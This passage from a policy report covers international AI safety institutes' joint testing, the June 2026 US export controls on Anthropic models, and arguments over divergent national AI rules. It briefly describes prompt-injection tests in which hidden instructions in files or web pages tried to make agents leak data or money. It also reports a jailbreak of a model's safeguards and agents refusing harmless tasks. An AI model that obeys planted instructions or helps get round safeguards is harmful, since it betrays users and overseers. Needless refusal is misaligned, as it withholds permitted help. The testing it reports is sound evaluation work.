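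Human reviewers had a different problem, because some verdicts depend on local law. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers and pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test respect for copyright no longer did so there. The poem is still protected in Britain. Two institutes could therefore apply their own law correctly to the same answer and disagree about whether the model had passed.

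The joint exercise on AI agents was the largest. In some tests of fraud and data leaks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The institutes simulated the agents' tools so that nobody could be harmed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a large closed model and 23% for a smaller open one.

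These rates are less alarming than they look because not every failure was harmful. An agent failed if it carried out all or part of a harmful action, but it could also fail a harmless task by refusing to help or, in some of these tasks, by being unable to operate the tools. Failures on harmless tasks were common, at around 30% in English. A regulator worried about misuse would have to distinguish them from harmful actions.

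The samples were also small. If an agent passes 40% of 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 156) ≈ 0.08). The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. Agents did slightly better in English than in other languages overall, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern.

Automatic grading worked worse for agents than for chat. The two grading models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both graders classed the request as benign.

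For the hacking tasks, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office all started with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. South Korea's institute, using a different model, found no significant effect of temperature in the fraud and leak tests. The agents in the hacking tests also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which is worrying because a broken test of dangerous abilities makes a model look safer than it is.

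UK AISI advises finding the best settings for each model before the full test. This gives a better idea of what a model can do, but the simplest way to make scores comparable is to use the same settings in every test. Institutes could report both a score at fixed settings and one at the best settings they found. That would cost more, though probably less than having every country run its own test from scratch.

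None of the exercises produced a result that a regulator could use to clear or block a model. The institutes named Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but did not reveal which scored higher, and they did not name the agents. The three models they named are now far behind the frontier. The American institute, which helped lead the pilot, is missing from the participant lists for both later exercises, although Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました* gives the number of participating countries as ten.

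### Guidance in 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, offers guidance based on the network's experience and lists eight points of agreement. For instance, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe it well enough for others to repeat, include estimates of uncertainty and check transcripts for faults. Members and outside experts did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. This matters because a developer would need a common template to give one test report to several governments.

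The network completed its first best-practice document in time for a July meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document helps evaluators choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and find errors. The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, limited the document to automated tests of models (NAAIMES, 2026). It therefore leaves out experiments that measure how much a model helps a person in a laboratory, which are among the more informative tests of biological weapons risk. The network plans to cover agents next.

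Members also published their own views on the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold successful jailbreaks and test questions about weapons. This is sensible, but a foreign regulator would want to see those details before relying on a test of the most serious risks. Those details could not go in a public repository, so governments would also need a confidential channel.

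In its own programme, NIST is trying a simpler way to make results comparable by testing every submitted model on the same data with the same metrics. According to its *AITE FAQ*, NIST also keeps the data out of the models' training sets, and planned to start with a very limited number of models in summer 2026. Using a single tester removes differences in method, but other governments would have to trust an American agency.

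### The promised repository

According to the text published by the Dutch government, the signatories of the Paris Call promised a standard format for their findings and a shared public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Under the same text, the network could help make methods and results more comparable. But only four of the network's ten members signed (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom). Singapore, which led most of the joint testing, did not. The G7 chair's October statement also mentions the network as one of several existing efforts that governments could use, 春夏冬 reported.

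By early December there was no public sign that the signatories had started on the repository. They could build on existing work. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common file format and runs a public collection of results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a tool that converts results from three widely used testing programs, including Inspect, which the British institute developed. In September, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) described joint work by that institute and EvalEval. Contributors to the *Every Eval Ever* collection may leave fields blank, which attracts more results but lets in scores without the settings needed to interpret them. Governments could adopt the format and make those fields compulsory.

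### How close is a shared test?

None of the laws on general-purpose models in the EU, the American states, South Korea or China gives legal effect to the network's results. The closest link is an indirect one in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The AI Office could cite the network's guidance as evidence of what the state of the art is, though a developer could dispute this. The Office could also use what it learned in the joint exercises when it tests a model itself, but any order that followed would rest on the Office's own powers.

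It will probably be years before several regulators accept the same test. The institutes would have to agree on how to test for a serious risk, such as help with biological weapons, and show that different teams get similar scores for the same named model. They would also need permission to share confidential evidence. Regulators would then have to accept the result, and many of them are not in the network, including California's Office of Emergency Services and the authorities in New York and Illinois. So far the institutes have made progress mainly on method, and mainly for tests that a computer can grade.

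### Technical work without political agreement

In November 2024, Hersey asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the American institute's future could hamper the new cooperation. The network kept working despite these doubts and finished its largest exercise while it had no settled chair. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but it stayed in the network and hosted the December meeting in San Diego. People can fairly cite this record in favour of informal technical work, which lets engineers compare details such as temperature settings without any minister having to give way.

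The network has survived partly by avoiding questions that divide governments. If every institute agreed that a model raised a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 5%, the EU could still order the developer to withdraw the model while another government allowed it. With better measurements, the two governments would at least know that they disagreed about acceptable risk and not about the facts, but the developer would still have to satisfy both.

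Still, the technical work is worth doing before the politics is settled, because regulators take a long time to learn to trust each other's methods, as they did with medicine inspections, which took 21 years. Smaller groups may also get further than the full network. By the time of the pilot, the American and British institutes had tested an Anthropic model together and could publish results that named it, which participants in the larger exercises avoided doing.

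## Why governments keep different rules

Even if every government tested models the same way, their laws would still differ. Some governments gain from the differences, because their rules protect their companies, their security or their influence abroad. Some also believe that their rules are right, or that a single world rulebook would be a mistake whoever wrote it. Politicians usually mix the two kinds of reason and seldom admit to the selfish ones, so the texts they sign or refuse to sign are often better evidence of their motives than their speeches.

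### American, British and European interests

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 for almost opposite reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, and complained about the EU's privacy law and its law on online platforms. The British government had wanted a more definite text on national security and global governance. Downing Street said it did not know the American reasons, but many observers suspected that Britain also wanted to please Washington.

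The declarations the two governments signed afterwards mostly fit these explanations. The United States accepted the New Delhi declaration, which relies on voluntary measures, and a G7 ministers' declaration in May 2026 that, as CP24 (2026) reported, promised an "innovation-friendly approach" to AI's risks. Britain joined the Paris Call in November 2026, which is largely about security. But it had also signed the New Delhi declaration, which was hardly stronger on security than the text it rejected in 2025, so its stated objection to that text was probably not its only reason for refusing.

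The US government can reasonably object to EU AI rules on grounds of national interest. Most frontier developers are American, so American companies bear much of the burden of these rules, and Americans cannot vote out the legislators who wrote them. Rules that slow those companies may also help their Chinese competitors. European governments can answer that nobody forces OpenAI or Google to sell in Europe, and that Europeans are the ones harmed if a model sold there fails.

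The Trump administration has backed its argument with trade threats. In February 2025 the president signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that burden American companies. That November the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also accused many international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. That September a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

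At home, the administration has been less consistent. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House opposed regulation but intervened case by case without clear rules. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes an executive order of 2 June that told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The order also told them to design a framework in which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. In October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration seems to object more to control of AI by foreign governments and international organisations than to control by its own government.

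The EU has an interest in keeping its rules. Its market of about 450 million people gives it influence over companies based elsewhere, and repealing the AI Act after a tariff threat would invite more threats. But European companies also find the Act burdensome. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then in November proposed the Digital Omnibus, with its narrower delay for high-risk systems.

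The Commission says this simplifies the rules without reducing protection, while more than 100 civil society groups called the wider package a rollback of digital rights. Because of the delay, someone denied a loan in early 2027 because of a faulty scoring system will not yet have the Act's high-risk protections. But the EU postponed those protections rather than repealing them, so it has conceded much less than Washington wanted.

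### The export controls of June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, allied governments had a more urgent problem than the differences between their laws. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It offered Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and restricted Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

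Anthropic later explained the background in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but it could point to specific models, some made by competitors, that others could test.

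Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

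The order alarmed allies. Organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, had previously used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset", and that the order began an era of using American AI as a weapon against allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", according to the Associated Press article *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

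The G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the order. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access to advanced American models with US officials, mainly Lutnick. Diplomats described a plan to let "trusted partners" use the models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The partners could be countries or companies. If France were a partner, its government might decide which hospitals could use a model. If only companies could be partners, Washington could choose among French companies without asking Paris.

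European leaders appealed to American self-interest. Ursula von der Leyen pointed out that the European and American financial systems were connected, so a bank that could not defend itself in Frankfurt might be a problem in New York too. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron argued nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. According to The National, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology to be available to all countries but admitted Europe also had to catch up.

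The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind went further and proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada supported the idea, but the meeting produced nothing binding. At the end of the summit, Macron (2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*) listed nine statements the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to critical minerals. None was about access to models. Macron promised a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share information about security, and said ministers would meet in September to finalise it.

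The US government then restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for US and foreign partners. In exchange, the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the option to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

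### What became of the trusted partners

The phrase "trusted partners" predated the summit. The June executive order had used it for those who would receive a model after the government's early access, and the government later used it mainly for this American programme. *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the "trusted partners" the government allowed to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all in the United States.

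Companies want to be on the list because members can use the most advanced models before the public does. But The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found in September that outsiders did not understand how the programme worked. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the administration had reportedly finished the wider framework in early August without publishing it.

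Even Britain, which has one of the closest relationships with American developers, could not rely on access to their models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to American organisations.

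The administration reportedly reversed this request by 11 October. Two days later, Conner (2026) still could not tell in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The reversal was good news for British testers, but it is hard for them to plan a joint test around a policy that changes within three weeks.

The G7's follow-up, including the chair's October statement that 春夏冬 reported, has mostly concerned information about risks. There is no public sign of an agreement on which allied countries or companies are entitled to American models.

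Some allies have found other ways to coordinate. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO staff built and used AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help, after the company had given the alliance its most advanced cybersecurity AI. Such an arrangement can work quickly, but it covers only members of a military alliance, and Japan is the only G7 country outside NATO.

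### From whose rules to whose permission

Before June, governments mostly argued about whose rules a developer had to follow when it sold a model in several countries. The EU had leverage in that argument because it controlled access to its own market. Under an export control, however, the developer's home government decides whether the model reaches foreign customers at all.

None of the tools that make AI rules interoperable guarantees access to a model. A hospital in Lyon that used Fable 5 to check its software for security flaws would have lost the model on 12 June, although no European regulator had objected to it. Identical laws in Washington and Brussels or mutual recognition would not have helped, because the American order did not depend on whether Anthropic had complied with anyone's AI law.

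Lack of access also weakens regulators. The EU wanted Mythos partly to study what it could do, and the AI Office can hardly evaluate a model it cannot obtain. A European government that needs US government permission to use a model is also poorly placed to demand that the developer run an extra test. A large market gives regulators less bargaining power when the seller's government may forbid the sale.

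Allies are responding by trying to depend less on the United States. In June, Canada announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, and the European Commission proposed measures to support European AI and computing. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch". If these plans succeed, more governments will have a domestic developer to protect, which could make it harder for them to agree on rules. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, observes that G7 members intend to pursue both independence and cooperation, but leaves open whether they can do both.

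The disruption was limited. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and the public outside the United States got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks. But the government has shown that it can withdraw a model overnight, and it has not published rules for when it would do so again, so foreign customers have to plan for that possibility.

### China, the UN and the developing countries

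China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD and has proposed its own international body. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. A Chinese action plan published at the same time gives the UN a central role and covers shared computing infrastructure, open-source models, safety, technical standards and help for developing countries.

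China would benefit from this arrangement, because it would help set an agenda that the G7 now sets without it, and Chinese companies could find new users for their models. But its complaint about exclusive groups fairly describes the G7, and events in June 2026 made its offer more attractive. A government in Africa or South-East Asia may reasonably prefer a Chinese model that it can download and keep over a better American one that Washington can switch off. The proposals do much less for common safety rules, because they include little about who would check developers' tests or stop a dangerous release.

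The UN offers a forum that includes both powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make binding rules. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they summarise the evidence on the risks and benefits of non-military AI, without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

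Even this modest arrangement divided the G7. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including America's main allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation said the UN was exceeding its mandate. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a larger problem.

The G7 and the EU can still settle many questions without China, because most of the other leading developers, and many of the customers who pay the most, are based in their member countries. If these governments agreed on one format for safety reports and one deadline for reporting incidents, OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI would have strong reason to follow them, and other countries could adopt them later.

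Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, is optimistic about this, arguing that the members all want to keep China from winning the AI race and that the United States needs its allies' help. By the G7 Research Group's count, members' compliance with their 2025 AI, quantum and digital commitments averaged 91%, and was 84% for the United States. Those figures are encouraging about the members' reliability, but many G7 commitments require little, so high compliance doesn't show whether a government would change a law it cared about.

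A G7 agreement would not bind Chinese developers, several of which publish capable models for anyone to download. If one of those models helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, the G7 could not recall the downloaded copies even if the model exceeded a G7 threshold, and the outbreak could spread to G7 countries. China's absence also limits what the members can agree on, since an American negotiator can reject almost any burdensome rule by saying that Chinese companies would not have to follow it.

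Developing countries are missing for a different reason. Few have a frontier developer, so the G7 can write rules for developers without them. But the G7 countries have only about a tenth of the world's people, and Bitter is right to question whether such a framework can claim universal legitimacy. Governments with no say in the rules also have little reason to enforce them, for instance by refusing to host a data centre for a developer that wants to avoid regulation elsewhere.

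### The case for different rules

Some people would keep different rules even if every government acted in good faith, partly on the grounds that nobody yet knows which rules work. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made a similar case in 1932, writing that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, while California will not. California can adopt the same requirement if the audits find serious problems that companies had missed. If they prove to be expensive paperwork, only Illinois will have made the mistake.

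Suppose each of three approaches has a 40% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons. If the whole world adopts one of them, it has a 40% chance of having rules that don't work. If three governments each try a different one, the chance that all three fail is 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). This helps only if someone measures the results and the other governments are willing to switch.

The argument works better for uses of AI than for frontier models. New York City and Chicago can have different rules on hiring software, and researchers can compare what happens to applicants. But a developer usually sells much the same frontier model everywhere. If an Illinois audit makes the model safer, people in California get the safer model too, so researchers can't use them as a comparison group. Governments can still learn which rule produces clearer reports or helps people find problems sooner.

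Differences in values can justify different rules even when governments know which rules work. Germany bans Holocaust denial, while the American constitution protects it. Europeans have generally given privacy more weight against commercial freedom than Americans have. Countries can also agree on the size of a risk but disagree on whether the benefits justify it. There is a good democratic case for letting the people who would live with the consequences decide, and a common rule would make some of them follow a decision made by others.

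But values explain only some of the differences. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident and California allows 15 days, which probably doesn't reflect a deep moral disagreement. Governments can also invoke values to protect an industry or silence critics. China says its controls on AI output protect public order and national sovereignty. A foreign government can respect China's right to make its own laws without accepting that description.

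Defenders of different rules also fear that a common minimum would be weak. In a forum that works by consensus, the least willing government decides how strict the text can be, as happened in New Delhi. If the EU had agreed in 2023 to regulate only as far as every G7 member would go, it would probably have no binding duties for general-purpose models today.

This is a strong argument against a common limit on how strict rules can be, but it is much weaker against a common minimum. Governments could agree on a few minimum duties and let anyone add more, as the EU often does in consumer and environmental law. A common minimum becomes dangerous if it replaces stricter rules, as it might if Congress overrode the state laws. Keeping rules separate doesn't guarantee that they stay strict, because governments competing for investment can each weaken their laws.

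### Duplication, gaps and shared risks

Opponents of differing national rules most often complain about duplicated effort. Kirton argues that technology companies should not have to meet eight sets of regulations, one for each G7 member and one for the EU. The paperwork costs a frontier developer little, so this is a fairly weak reason for a country to give up a rule it values. It is a stronger reason when the differences burden small firms or delay launches.

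Governments can also cut duplication without giving up their values. The Völkerrechtsblog post cites EU privacy law, which lets the Commission recognise that another country's different rules protect personal data adequately. But the EU's Court of Justice struck down such arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. Countries can recognise rules based on somewhat different values, but the recognition that companies rely on may not last.

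Gaps between jurisdictions are a more serious problem. According to the same post, companies can operate from a permissive country and reach stricter ones through intermediaries. The EU has closed part of this gap by applying its rules to foreign developers too. It has less control over a model that a foreign company uses only internally, or one that Europeans download from a server abroad.

Differences in rules matter most when the harm crosses borders. In a hypothetical example, five countries each have one frontier developer. A developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a worldwide disaster each year under strict rules and a 2% chance under lax rules. If four countries are strict and one is lax, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 3.9%, and about half of that risk comes from the lax country.

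If the four strict countries tightened their rules enough to halve their own risk again, the total would fall to about 3.0%. If they instead persuaded the fifth country to adopt their existing rules, the total would fall to about 2.5%. Past a certain point, then, a government protects its citizens better by getting a foreign developer up to an ordinary standard than by making its own standard stricter. It also has a legitimate interest in how much risk the fifth country accepts, because other countries share that risk.

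The case for different rules is much stronger for copyright, speech and hiring than for biological weapons or a loss of control over AI. The EU could keep its copyright rules and China could keep its censorship while both applied the same limit to models that help people make pathogens. They would still have to check each other's compliance. When a government restricts access to its most capable models, as the United States did in June and September 2026, checking becomes harder even for its allies.
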